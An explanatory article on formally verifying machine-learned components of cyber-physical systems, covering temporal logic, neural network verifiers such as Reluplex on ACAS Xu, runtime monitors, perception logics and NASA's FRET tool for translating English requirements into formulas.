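# Verifying machine-learned components of cyber-physical systems against requirements written in English

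## What is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, and what does assuring one involve?

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, uses software to sense and act on the physical world. In many of these systems, part of the software is now a neural network or another model trained on data, usually because nobody could write the rule down by hand. That part is a learning-enabled component, and a system that contains one is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. Assuring such a system means giving people who did not build it, such as regulators, good grounds for believing that it does what it must and avoids prohibited behavior.

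Requirements specify what a system must do or avoid, and people mostly write them in ordinary language. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) discuss a requirement for a self-driving car that could be written in a requirements document as follows: the vehicle shall decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears in the front view. Getting from that sentence to a certifier's approval takes several steps, any of which can go wrong.

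### The loop from sensor to action

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. A camera records an image, and perception software turns it into a description of the scene, such as a stop sign forty metres ahead. A planner decides to stop, a controller works out how hard to brake, and the brakes slow the car. The next image shows the sign from slightly closer, so every action changes what the sensors record next. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can get lost or change meaning at each handover in this cycle. A system may therefore misbehave even if the model inside it has excellent benchmark scores.

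Learned components can appear almost anywhere in the loop. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, present an emergency braking system with two of them in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network trained on 8,160 images estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from the camera picture. A second network, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), sets the braking force based on that distance and the car's speed. The simulation advances in steps of a twentieth of a second. The car starts at 90 to 100 km/h, roughly 100 metres from a stationary vehicle, and should stop one to three metres short of it. Rain in this simulation alters the picture but not the car's physical behaviour. It can still affect the braking, because it changes the error in the distance estimate that the second network uses.

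In the same group's underwater vehicle, one learned component interprets the sonar, another chooses speed and heading, and a conventional controller carries out the command. Their small race car uses a single network to map camera images directly to steering angles, which engineers call end-to-end control. This design has no intermediate description of the scene, so there is no obvious place to check whether the car has detected a stop sign.

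### Verification and validation

Before a machine can check the car against the stop-sign requirement, somebody has to restate the requirement as a formal specification, in a logic with exact meaning. A first attempt might be:

always (`sign` → `decelerate`)

The arrow stands for "if … then". The words `sign` and `decelerate` are predicates, basic statements that are true or false at a given moment. Engineers check the system against the formula and submit the results as evidence to whoever decides whether the car may go on the road.

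NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes verification, which answers "Are we building the product right?", from validation, which answers "Are we building the right product?" Suppose a car brakes for every stop sign in its camera's view, including signs that face a side road, and the driver behind runs into it. Verification succeeds because the car satisfies the formula, but validation fails because nobody wanted a car that does this. Since the English sentence is translated into a formula, validation has to check both that the formula matches the sentence and that the sentence captures what people need.

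The formula fits on one line only because the predicate `sign` leaves out the hard part, which is defining a stop sign in terms of pixels. Nobody knows how to do that, and Xie and colleagues observe that if somebody did, the car would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

### Temporal logic on five time steps

The word "always" in the formula is an operator of temporal logic, a logic for describing how things change over time. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using it to check computer programs. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand such formulas, uses the example that whenever someone presses a lift's call button, the lift eventually arrives at that floor. To check a run of the lift, a program goes through the recorded states and looks for an arrival after every call.

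Such a record is a trace. For each time step it lists which predicates are true. Here is a short one for the car:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sign` (a stop sign is in view) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `decelerate` (the car is slowing down) | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Pnueli's original logic deals with traces that never end. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits the version for finite traces to De Giacomo and Vardi in 2013, and its three main operators work as follows, for any statements A and B and any step *i*:

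- "always A" holds at step *i* if A holds at *i* and at every later step of the trace;
- "eventually A" holds at step *i* if A holds at *i* or at some later step;
- "A until B" holds at step *i* if B holds at some step *j*, no earlier than *i*, and A holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. In the trace above, "eventually `decelerate`" is true because the car decelerates at step 3, and "always `sign`" is false because no sign is in view at step 0. The formula "(not `decelerate`) until `sign`" is true because the sign comes into view at step 2 and the car is not decelerating at steps 0 and 1. If no sign had appeared, this last formula would be false, since "until" requires its right-hand side to become true at some point.

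At steps 0 and 1 there is no sign, so "`sign` → `decelerate`" holds trivially. At step 2 there is a sign but no deceleration, so the implication is false, and the requirement "always (`sign` → `decelerate`)" is therefore false for the whole trace, whatever happens afterwards. A looser formula, "always (`sign` → eventually `decelerate`)", is true because the deceleration at step 3 follows the sign at step 2.

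Neither formula matches the sentence's meaning exactly. If a step lasts a twentieth of a second, a car at 100 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in one step, and it fails the strict formula because of a delay that no real brake could avoid. A car can satisfy the loose formula even if it starts to brake at the last step of the trace, possibly well beyond the sign. Signal temporal logic, an extension that handles real-valued signals such as speed, allows a time bound, such as "eventually, within 0.2 seconds". Someone has to choose that bound, because "as soon as" doesn't specify a number.

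### What testing, proof and monitoring can each show

Once the requirement is a formula, the simplest check is to run the car and inspect the trace. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 turn rules from the Texas traffic handbook into structured scenarios, which they converted into scripts for the CARLA simulator. The driving model MMFN failed to stop at a stop sign. Of two other systems, one hit the vehicle in front and one did not respond to a pedestrian crossing the road. A single failed run like MMFN's is enough to refute the claim that a system meets its requirement. Passing runs are weaker evidence because testing, in the words of NASA's guidance on product verification, "produces data at discrete points", and the next junction the car reaches may differ from those tested.

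A formal proof covers every case in a set, including cases that nobody has tried. Johnson (2025), in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, defines verification as proving that a model of a system satisfies a specification, where both have precise meanings. Researchers have long verified traditional software this way, and over the past decade they have extended the approach to neural networks.

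*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural-network verifier as a tool that takes a network *f*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a condition *Q* on its outputs, and tries to establish that for every input *x*, *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*)). It searches for a counterexample, an *x* that meets *P* while *f*(*x*) breaks *Q*, and either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time. Trying inputs one at a time would never finish, so the verifier reasons about whole sets. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron that computes 2*x* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. If *x* ranges from 0 to 1, then 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. This proves for infinitely many inputs that the output never exceeds 1.5. Some verifiers compute sets of possible outputs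 in this way for each layer of a large network. The computed set may be larger than the true set, but the proof is still sound, because if the larger set contains no bad output, the network cannot produce one. Other verifiers translate every neuron into a constraint and use a constraint solver to search for a violation.

How useful such a proof is depends on the set of inputs it covers. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that outputs collision-avoidance advice for an aircraft from five measurements, such as distance and angle. One of its properties is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. No such range defines which camera images contain a stop sign, so proofs about image networks usually cover images close to a particular picture. Karsai and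 colleagues proved in just under ten minutes, on one processor core, that VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is robust on one such set. The set consisted of one image with varying small amounts of a fixed noise pattern added, which is a short line in the space of all images. The report on the field's annual contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), still describes neural-network verification as an open problem.

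A property proved for a network may also fail in the version that runs in the car. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that solvers often treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed versions use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a method by Jia and Rinard for finding floating-point inputs that violate a property already proved for real numbers.

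A runtime monitor is a program that checks a condition while the system operates and raises an alarm if the condition fails. It checks the actual run, including in weather and traffic that no tester thought of, but gives no information about other runs. The alarm may also come too late. A monitor for the strict stop-sign formula, for example, raises its alarm only once the car has failed to brake. Some monitors predict problems to avoid this delay. On the race car of Karsai and colleagues, a program computes which positions the car could reach in the next moments under the network's command, and switches to a slower, simpler controller if any of them touches an obstacle. The car had collisions without this check and none with it.

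A monitor also needs a way to tell whether its predicates are true. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues warn that some properties depend on physical states that no sensor measures. In the stop sign example, the monitor might take the value of `sign` from the same perception software that steers the car. If that software misses a sign, `sign` is false in the monitor's record, so the formula holds trivially and the monitor raises no alarm.

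### Assurance cases and certification

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. It is needed because test logs, proofs and monitoring records do not establish this by themselves. Karsai and colleagues draw theirs as a tree, with a broad safety claim at the top and, at the leaves, claims narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support directly. For the car, the top claim might be that it handles junctions safely. A lower claim would be that it obeys stop signs, supported by claims about how far away the detector finds signs in rain, whether the controller brakes when the detector reports one, and whether the brakes can stop the car in the remaining distance.

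In certification, an outside authority judges the evidence for a system. NASA describes it as an audit in which the authority receives the evidence that a design is fit for use, and a project goes through it once, however many units it builds. The evidence required depends on the industry and its standards. A component that its maker retrains every few months is hard to fit into a one-off audit, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue that the assurance case for such a system has to stay open to revision after deployment.

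### What a proof about a component is worth

A proof about a network is a leaf of that tree, and the branches above it need support too. Cordeiro and colleagues spell out what it takes to get from the network to the program around it. Write *f* for the network, *e* for the step that encodes the situation as input numbers, *u* for the step that turns output numbers back into something meaningful, and *s* for the surrounding program. The argument then needs three proofs:

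1. The network *f* has a property Ξ, stated in terms of input and output numbers.
2. Any network with property Ξ, once wrapped in *e* and *u*, has a property Φ, stated in terms of the problem: signs, speeds, commands.
3. Any component with property Φ makes the whole program *s* satisfy Ψ, the property that people want of the program.

Neural-network verifiers prove Ξ. For the stop-sign requirement, the hard part is getting from Ξ to Φ, because Φ refers to stop signs and Ξ can refer only to numbers. A predicate's grounding is the link between the predicate and what the sensors record. Here that link depends on a camera and a trained network, neither of which includes a definition of a stop sign. Even with all three proofs complete, people would still have to judge whether the formula Ψ means what the English sentence means.

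A proof about a component is therefore only as useful as the link between its formula and the requirement. Suppose a verifier proves that the car's controller commands braking whenever its input `sign` equals 1, at every speed and distance. If a branch half covers a stop sign and the detector outputs 0, the car drives through the junction even though the theorem is still true.

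## Why do English requirements resist being written as formal specifications?

An English requirement can be hard to formalise for three reasons, which people often confuse. It may be ambiguous, so that several formulas fit it equally well. It may contain ungrounded words, which nobody can define in terms of what the sensors record. Or it may be incomplete, because its writer took exceptions, thresholds or operating conditions for granted. These problems need different remedies. For example, an engineer can settle an ambiguity by asking the writer what the sentence meant, but the writer cannot define a stop sign in pixels any more than the engineer can.

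### Ambiguity

In the stop-sign requirement, "appears" could mean the moment a sign comes into view or the whole time it is visible. The formula "always (`sign` → `decelerate`)" requires the car to slow down the whole time. A car that has stopped correctly in front of the sign violates this formula, because the sign is still in view but the car is no longer slowing down. If "appears" means only the first moment, the car can comply by braking for one time step and then speeding up again, which the writer presumably didn't want either.

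"Maintain a safe distance" is ambiguous because the distance could be measured in metres or in seconds. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, formalise it both ways for an automated parking system. One version requires the planned path to stay at least one metre from every obstacle, and the other requires it to stay at least one second from a collision. For a car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h, one second is about 28 metres. At half a metre per second it is 50 centimetres, so in a car park the one-second rule can be less strict than the one-metre rule.

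"Always detect pedestrians" could mean detecting every pedestrian in every frame, or it could allow an occasional miss. Bensalem and colleagues write a tolerant version in English, in which the detector may miss an object at most once in X frames. Their formula treats a frame as good if the detector finds every pedestrian within range, and it requires X − 1 good frames before any bad one. Suppose X is 10, and the detector misses one pedestrian in frame 20 and a different one in frame 21. It has missed each only once, which the English seems to allow, but the formula is false because two consecutive frames contain a miss.

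Their stop-sign example has a similar mismatch. In the English gloss, a car that is not stopped has not identified a stop sign with a probability of at least 0.9 in the last 0.3 seconds. Taken literally, this requires a car to be stopped at the instant it recognises a sign, whereas the formula allows it 0.3 seconds to stop. The formula's rule is more natural, although a car at 50 km/h would have to brake at nearly five times the acceleration of gravity to obey it.

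### Missing groundings

"Maintain a safe distance" is hard to formalise because someone must decide which things the car has to keep its distance from. A wall counts, and a drifting plastic bag presumably doesn't. The distance itself is not much of a problem, since a laser scanner (lidar) measures it directly. "Pedestrian" and "stop sign" are even harder to specify, because the camera supplies only colours. Seshia (2021) asks in the lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, "How do you specify 'a car'?"

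A predicate such as "pedestrian" can refer either to a person who is really there or to something the detector labels as a person. Bensalem and colleagues use a separate symbol for each meaning. Their basic detection requirement is that for every real pedestrian within X metres, the detector reports a pedestrian at almost the same position. An engineer can check this in a simulator, which stores every pedestrian's true position, or on hand-labelled recordings. A car on the road can't check it because it has only the detector's output.

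### What the sentence leaves out

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, formalise the safe-distance requirement in signal temporal logic as:

always (`moving` → distance to any object > Δ)

The same requirement appears on Seshia's 2021 slides without the condition `moving`. Under that version, a parked car violates its safety requirement if a pedestrian walks up and leans on it. The English sentence gives no value for Δ, and it also omits the `moving` condition, because no human reader would need it.

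Specifying pedestrian detection requires several more decisions. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ask in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* whether a classifier must correctly classify every object within lidar range, or every object at least some number of pixels across. A related project description, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, adds the questions of how many frames a misclassification may last and how long the system should keep tracking an object hidden behind another.

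Rules of the road also have unstated exceptions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) gives the example of driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Such exceptions vary between countries. The paper notes that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. For the stop-sign requirement, someone has to decide whether a car may brake late when a lorry is close behind it. Someone also has to define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to operate, including whether it covers fog.

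Fisher and colleagues conclude that turning written standards into specifications that tools can check "is not possible" at present. This seems too pessimistic for thresholds and exceptions, which people can decide on and write down, even if the decisions are hard and contentious.

### A requirement that does go into numbers

The collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu shows how formalisation goes when grounding is not a problem. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*, developers first stored its turning advice for unmanned aircraft in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns because certified avionics hardware has limited memory. They then trained 45 neural networks that can replace the table and together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical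 separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the lowest score marks the best action.

The property about an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft forbids "clear of conflict" to get the lowest score. Katz and colleagues formalised it with bounds on the network's five inputs:

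| English | Input | Bounds | In other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not mentioned) | distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 457 to 549 metres |
| "directly ahead" | angle to the intruder θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| "moving towards" | intruder's relative heading ψ | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of head-on |
| (not mentioned) | own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 1,075 km/h |
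| (not mentioned) | intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 1,053 km/h |

For every input within these bounds, the formula requires that

score(clear of conflict) > the smallest of the other four scores.

The verifier, also called Reluplex, searched for an input that breaks this rule. It found none in the 42 networks to which the property applies, after just under eight hours of computing in total. The property excludes the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors keep them from guaranteeing the result.

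The bounds cover far fewer situations than the English requirement does. At these speeds the aircraft close 1,800 feet in under a second, so the proof covers only encounters in which it is almost too late to turn. It does not cover an intruder that is slow or two miles away. It also leaves out half of the head-on headings, because the angle ψ runs from −π to π and both ends mean head-on, but the bound includes only the positive end.

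Still, anyone can see these gaps by comparing the table with the sentence, and an engineer can widen the bounds and rerun the verifier. This is possible because "directly ahead" refers to an angle, which the network receives as an input. The lookup table also helped because it already contained an answer to compare with the network's. For another property, about advice after a "weak left", Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

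A requirement can omit an exception even when its predicates are grounded. One property was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The English requirement lacked an exception for this behaviour, and the omission came to light only because the formula was precise enough to be shown false.

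### Why the same method fails for camera images

If we applied this method to the stop sign by giving a range for every pixel, the resulting set would contain almost every image, with or without a sign. The pixel at the centre of the image is red in one photograph of a stop sign, part of the white lettering in another, and part of a tree or the road in others. A range that allows for all of these admits nearly any colour, and the same is true of the other pixels.

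Engineers can instead collect photographs of stop signs and define a small region around each one that covers the photograph and close copies of it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as the most common approach, because the inputs that a network will meet in operation usually have no precise definition. A new photograph from a different angle will probably lie outside all the regions. Network size adds to the difficulty. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that networks which work directly on camera images can have millions of neurons, while each ACAS Xu network has only 300 in its hidden layers.

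### Does this make formalisation impossible?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, call it "hard, perhaps even impossible" to write a formal specification for a learned component whose task amounts to imitating human judgement. The point that Xie and colleagues make about machine learning supplies a reason. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody writes a formula over pixels that is true of exactly those images that contain a stop sign.
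2. A computer can evaluate the formula on any image, so the formula is itself a stop-sign detector.
3. Nobody would then need machine learning to detect stop signs.
4. Engineers do need machine learning for this, so nobody can write the formula.

This is a good explanation of why no handwritten definition exists, but it doesn't show that formalisation is impossible. ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the idea that a complete specification makes learning unnecessary. Its developers had a table with an answer for every situation but still trained networks to save memory.

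A definition also need not be usable as a detector. Let *R* be a renderer, a program that turns a description *s* of a scene into an image *R*(*s*). One can then define "image *x* contains a stop sign" as "*x* = *R*(*s*) for some scene *s* in which a stop sign is visible". This definition is exact, but using it to detect signs would mean searching all possible scenes for one that produces *x*. Verification can avoid the search by starting from the scenes, with a requirement such as "for every scene *s* with a stop sign in view, the network's output for *R*(*s*) is a braking command". *CAMUS*, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, proposes building specifications for perception from simulators. Such a specification covers only rendered images, and real photographs may differ from them.

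Every trained network is a formula over pixels, though an extremely long one, but nobody has a formula that a person could read and recognise as a definition of a stop sign. Only the predicate `sign` therefore has to come from training data, human labels or a simulator. Engineers can still write the rest of the requirement by hand, including "always", "if … then" and the time limit. Xie and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and put a trained network into the formula where the definition is missing.

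Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry prefer to avoid the predicate. They argue that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from other objects, and may not need an exact specification for the learned part. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, follows this approach by testing perception software inside a simulated system and checking a requirement on the whole system. The results separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. In an example on Seshia's slides, an image classifier in an emergency braking system makes several mistakes, including one that is of no concern and another that is a real hazard.

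A requirement on the whole car might be that it never crosses the stop line at a stop sign without stopping first. A simulator provides the exact position of the line. But on a real road without a reliable map, the car has to find the line or the sign with its camera, so the grounding problem returns.

### Logics over a detector's output

Another way around pixels is to write requirements about what the detector reports. Timed Quality Temporal Logic does this for objects in video frames. Skysong Innovations, which commercialises research from Arizona State University, gives an example: if the detector labels a cyclist with a probability above 70%, that probability does not fall below 60% in the next five frames. For every frame *i* and every object *o* in it, this amounts to:

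class(*o*, *i*) = cyclist and prob(*o*, *i*) > 0.7 → prob(*o*, *k*) ≥ 0.6 for *k* = *i* + 1, …, *i* + 5

If the detector gives a cyclist probabilities of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.58 in successive frames, the third value breaks the rule. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019) applied the logic to two widely used detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and argue that it gives useful information about their quality even without correctly labelled video for comparison.

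Hekmatnejad and colleagues add spatial operators to this logic. Their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic can express, for instance, that objects do not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one lidar point. Checking arbitrary formulas can be very slow, so they identify a restricted version of the logic whose formulas can be checked on recorded data in polynomial time.

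One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirements is that a new object receives a class within one second and keeps it until it disappears. In six frames from the KITTI driving dataset, SqueezeDet breaks this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian. The same kind of failure contributed to the fatal Uber accident in Tempe in 2018. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path.

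These logics assume that the detector outputs a list of separate objects, which a network that maps images directly to steering angles does not do. They also assume that it correctly identifies the same object from one frame to the next. If the tracking software gives the cyclist a new identity at the moment the label changes to "pedestrian", the data show one object disappearing and another appearing. Neither object has changed class, so the rule holds.

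A detector's output can also be consistent without being correct. For example, a detector that never reports a stop sign satisfies every rule of the form "if the detector reports a stop sign, then …". Hekmatnejad and colleagues' logic can compare a detector's output with the truth when both are available, but their examples use only one or the other. When they treated the human labels in public datasets as a detector's output, they found inconsistencies in the labels too.

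### Requirements based on human performance

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image, such as added frost or blur, should not affect what software recognises if it does not affect what people recognise. To let a machine check this requirement, they had to measure how much an image can change before the change affects what people recognise.

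Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had undergone one of eight transformations, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. For each transformation, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. They measured the visual change Δ on a scale from 0 to 1, based on an existing score for how much visual information survives. They then looked for the threshold *t* at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, accuracy did not fall significantly until Δ reached 0.84.

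The requirement for a classifier is then:

accuracy on altered images with Δ ≤ *t* ≥ accuracy on the originals

A companion requirement compares the classifier's predictions before and after the change without checking whether they are correct, so it needs no labels. For frost, its threshold is 0.91.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test is very strict. A classifier passes only if the upper end of the estimated drop in performance, after allowing for sampling error, is zero or less. A classifier that the changes did not affect would still fail about nineteen times in twenty. ResNet50, for example, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, which is compatible with no loss. Other failures were substantial. Under changes in contrast that people tolerate,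 the accuracy of a model called RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3%.

The method gives "visible" a measurable meaning without defining it in pixels, and it would work in principle for stop signs. But each new task and each new kind of image needs its own experiment. For the small, blurry pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the frost threshold for accuracy was 0.61. A 200-millisecond glance also sets a low standard, because a driver can watch a sign for several seconds. And the requirement only compares performance before and after a change. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier passes because it gets a third of the original images right and a third of the altered ones. A car would need a separate requirement for how many signs it detects in clear weather.

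### Partial specifications

Engineers can also specify some of what a correct detector must do without defining what it detects. Seshia and colleagues list several kinds of these partial specifications. Robustness requires that small changes to an input leave the output the same. Semantic invariance requires, for example, that moving or enlarging a car in a picture does not change whether the detector reports a car. Monotonicity requires the output to move in a certain direction when an input does. They give the example that a higher income should not hurt a loan application. For the stop sign, engineers might require that the detector's confidence does not fall as the car approaches.

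All of these are conditions on pairs of inputs, so they don't need a definition of a stop sign. For the same reason, a detector that outputs "no sign" for every image satisfies them all. Partial specifications therefore need an accompanying test of whether the outputs are correct.

Seshia and colleagues also propose a version of robustness defined over scenes instead of pixels. If two scenes are similar in ways that matter for driving, the network should give similar outputs for the images rendered from them. This kind of specification can cover a change in the sun's position, which can alter every pixel without moving the stop sign. It can also cover a branch in front of the sign, if the simulator includes branches.

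## How are English requirements translated into logic, and how often does the meaning survive?

Once people have agreed on thresholds and exceptions, someone has to turn each requirement into a formula. Engineers can write requirements in restricted English, a fixed grammar in which every sentence has one formal meaning, and have an ordinary program translate them, or they can write freely and ask a language model for the formula. Restricted English takes more effort because engineers must make decisions that ordinary English leaves open. Language models now produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time. But across four studies from 2026, the best translator in each got the meaning right between 28% and 83% of the time, and much of that range is due to differences in how researchers tested and scored the formulas.

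### Restricted English in NASA's FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates a restricted English called FRETish into logic. Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* gives the example "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". Each part of a FRETish sentence fills one of five fields, and the writer may leave the scope or the condition empty. The stop-sign requirement could become "Whenever sign, the car shall within 0.2 seconds satisfy decelerate".

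| Field | What it settles | Autopilot | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | in which part of the run the requirement applies | in cruising mode | (the whole run) |
| Condition | what sets it off | (none) | whenever `sign` |
| Component | what has to comply | the autopilot | the car |
| Timing | when the response has to hold | always | within 0.2 seconds |
| Response | what has to hold | if `altitude_hold` then `maintain_altitude` | `decelerate` |

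FRET assembles the formula from these fields. It can use operators that look backwards, which suits a program that watches a running system and knows only its past. "Historically A" holds if A is true now and was true at every earlier step. "Previously A" holds if A was true one step ago. "A since B" holds if B was true at some step and A has been true from that step onwards. For the cruising sentence, the construction goes as follows:

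1. The scope needs a start and an end. A step counts as `start` if `cruising` is true there and the step is either the first of the run or follows one where `cruising` was false. A step counts as `end` if `cruising` is false there but was true one step earlier.
2. The timing "always" requires the response at every step of the stretch, which gives (`response` since `start`).
3. The scope supplies a frame that applies this test when a stretch ends: historically (`end` → previously (`response` since `start`)).
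4. FRET simplifies this to historically (`cruising` → `response`), which also covers a stretch that has not ended yet. Filling in the response gives historically (`cruising` → (`altitude_hold` → `maintain_altitude`)).

Mavridou lists eight scopes, two kinds of condition and nine timings, which make 144 combinations. FRET builds the formula for each combination from parts, so nobody has to write all 144 by hand.

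### "Immediately" and "within" on the same trace

Mavridou discusses another autopilot requirement, taken from ten challenge problems by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. The autopilot must go from the TRANSITION state to the STANDBY state when the pilot is in control. Mavridou asks whether this change must happen immediately or within a time limit. Anyone who writes the requirement in FRETish has to choose, because "immediately" and "within" are different timings in that language.

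Let `control` mean that the autopilot's current state is TRANSITION and the pilot is in control. Let `switch` mean that the autopilot selects STANDBY as its next state. The two timings then give:

- immediately: always (`control` → `switch`)
- within two steps: always (`control` → (`switch` now, or one step later, or two steps later))

The formulas disagree on this trace:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
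|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `control` | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `switch` | no | no | no | yes | yes |

At step 1 the pilot is in control and the autopilot does not switch, so the "immediately" formula is false. The "within" formula is true, because the switch at step 3 comes no more than two steps after each step at which `control` is true. But if the pilot takes control at step 1 and lets go at step 2, the "within" formula still requires the autopilot to select STANDBY by step 3, which the writer may not have intended.

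Mavridou also asks whether the requirement applies every time its conditions hold or only when they become true. The same question arises for the stop sign because of the word "appears", and the answer matters there because a car waiting at the sign still has it in view. For the autopilot, the answer makes no difference provided that the selected state becomes the current state at the next step, because the switch ends the condition.

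### Requirements that conflict

Under another requirement, the same autopilot must go from TRANSITION to NOMINAL "when the system is supported and sensor data is good". If the pilot is in control and the sensor data is good, the autopilot must go to STANDBY under one requirement and to NOMINAL under the other. Each sentence is sensible by itself, and the conflict is easy to miss in a long document.

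A check for contradictions would also miss it, because both formulas are true of a run in which the pilot never takes control while the data is good. FRET therefore checks whether the requirements are realizable, meaning that some implementation could satisfy them for every permitted sequence of inputs. No autopilot can do that here, since it does not control when the pilot takes over. Checking realizability takes a lot of computation, so FRET splits the requirements into groups that share no state variables and checks each group separately. In Mavridou's example, 12 requirements fall into six groups.

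### What the ten challenge problems cover

Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues used all ten challenge problems as the case study for a complete tool chain in *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*. Engineers write requirements in FRETish and link the names in them to signals in Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems. The framework translates the resulting formulas into a form that verification tools accept, and it expresses any counterexample in terms of the original requirement. The researchers tested the translation extensively by machine.

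The autopilot's state-machine requirements suit this method because every term in them names something in the model. For example, `standby` is a variable, so nobody has to define what it means for the pilot to be in control. Some wording still needs interpretation, such as the requirement that exceeding the sensor limits shall "latch" a pull-up manoeuvre. "Latch" suggests that the manoeuvre stays on but doesn't specify what turns it off.

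Requirements for learned components are harder to fit into the fields. Mavridou describes an analysis of 770 requirements from missions and industry, which yielded 13 templates. One type of requirement sets a minimum accuracy in training and testing. Accuracy is a property of a whole set of examples, so no formula about a single run can express it. Such a formula also can't express an average over many repetitions, or robustness to small changes in an image, which involves comparing several inputs. A requirement to determine some parameter "with a high level of confidence" does not give a number.

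Mavridou and colleagues at NASA are adding a probability field for some of these cases. "The rover shall with probability < 0.01 eventually satisfy battery_depleted" becomes a formula for PRISM, a tool that calculates such probabilities from a model of the system. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in that model. For a camera that sometimes misses stop signs, somebody has to estimate how often it misses them in fog, at night and when they are behind branches.

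### From a sentence to a running monitor

A FRET formula can also be turned into a monitor that runs on board. The tool Ogma translates FRET's output into monitors for Copilot, a framework that generates C code with strict limits on its running time. None of these steps uses a learned model, so the same sentence always gives the same monitor. NASA has used FRET this way for rovers that map their surroundings, and developers exported requirements from a study of an experimental aircraft for use in monitors. The European laboratory CERN has used FRET to check industrial control software.

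Users in Mavridou's slides report that FRET is useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning". This testimony is favourable but doesn't measure how many errors the tool prevents. Restricted languages in general have little evidence from practical use. Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, reviewed 133 studies and found that most of the proposed languages lacked tool support. Researchers had tested most of them only on small demonstration examples or not at all, and few were in use.

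A sentence with one formal meaning can also mislead a reader who assumes another. Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, give an example from PENG, an older restricted English. In PENG, "the signal is not yellow or blue" is true of a blue signal, because "not" applies only to "yellow". Most English speakers would take it to rule out both colours. So everyone who writes or approves the requirements has to learn the grammar.

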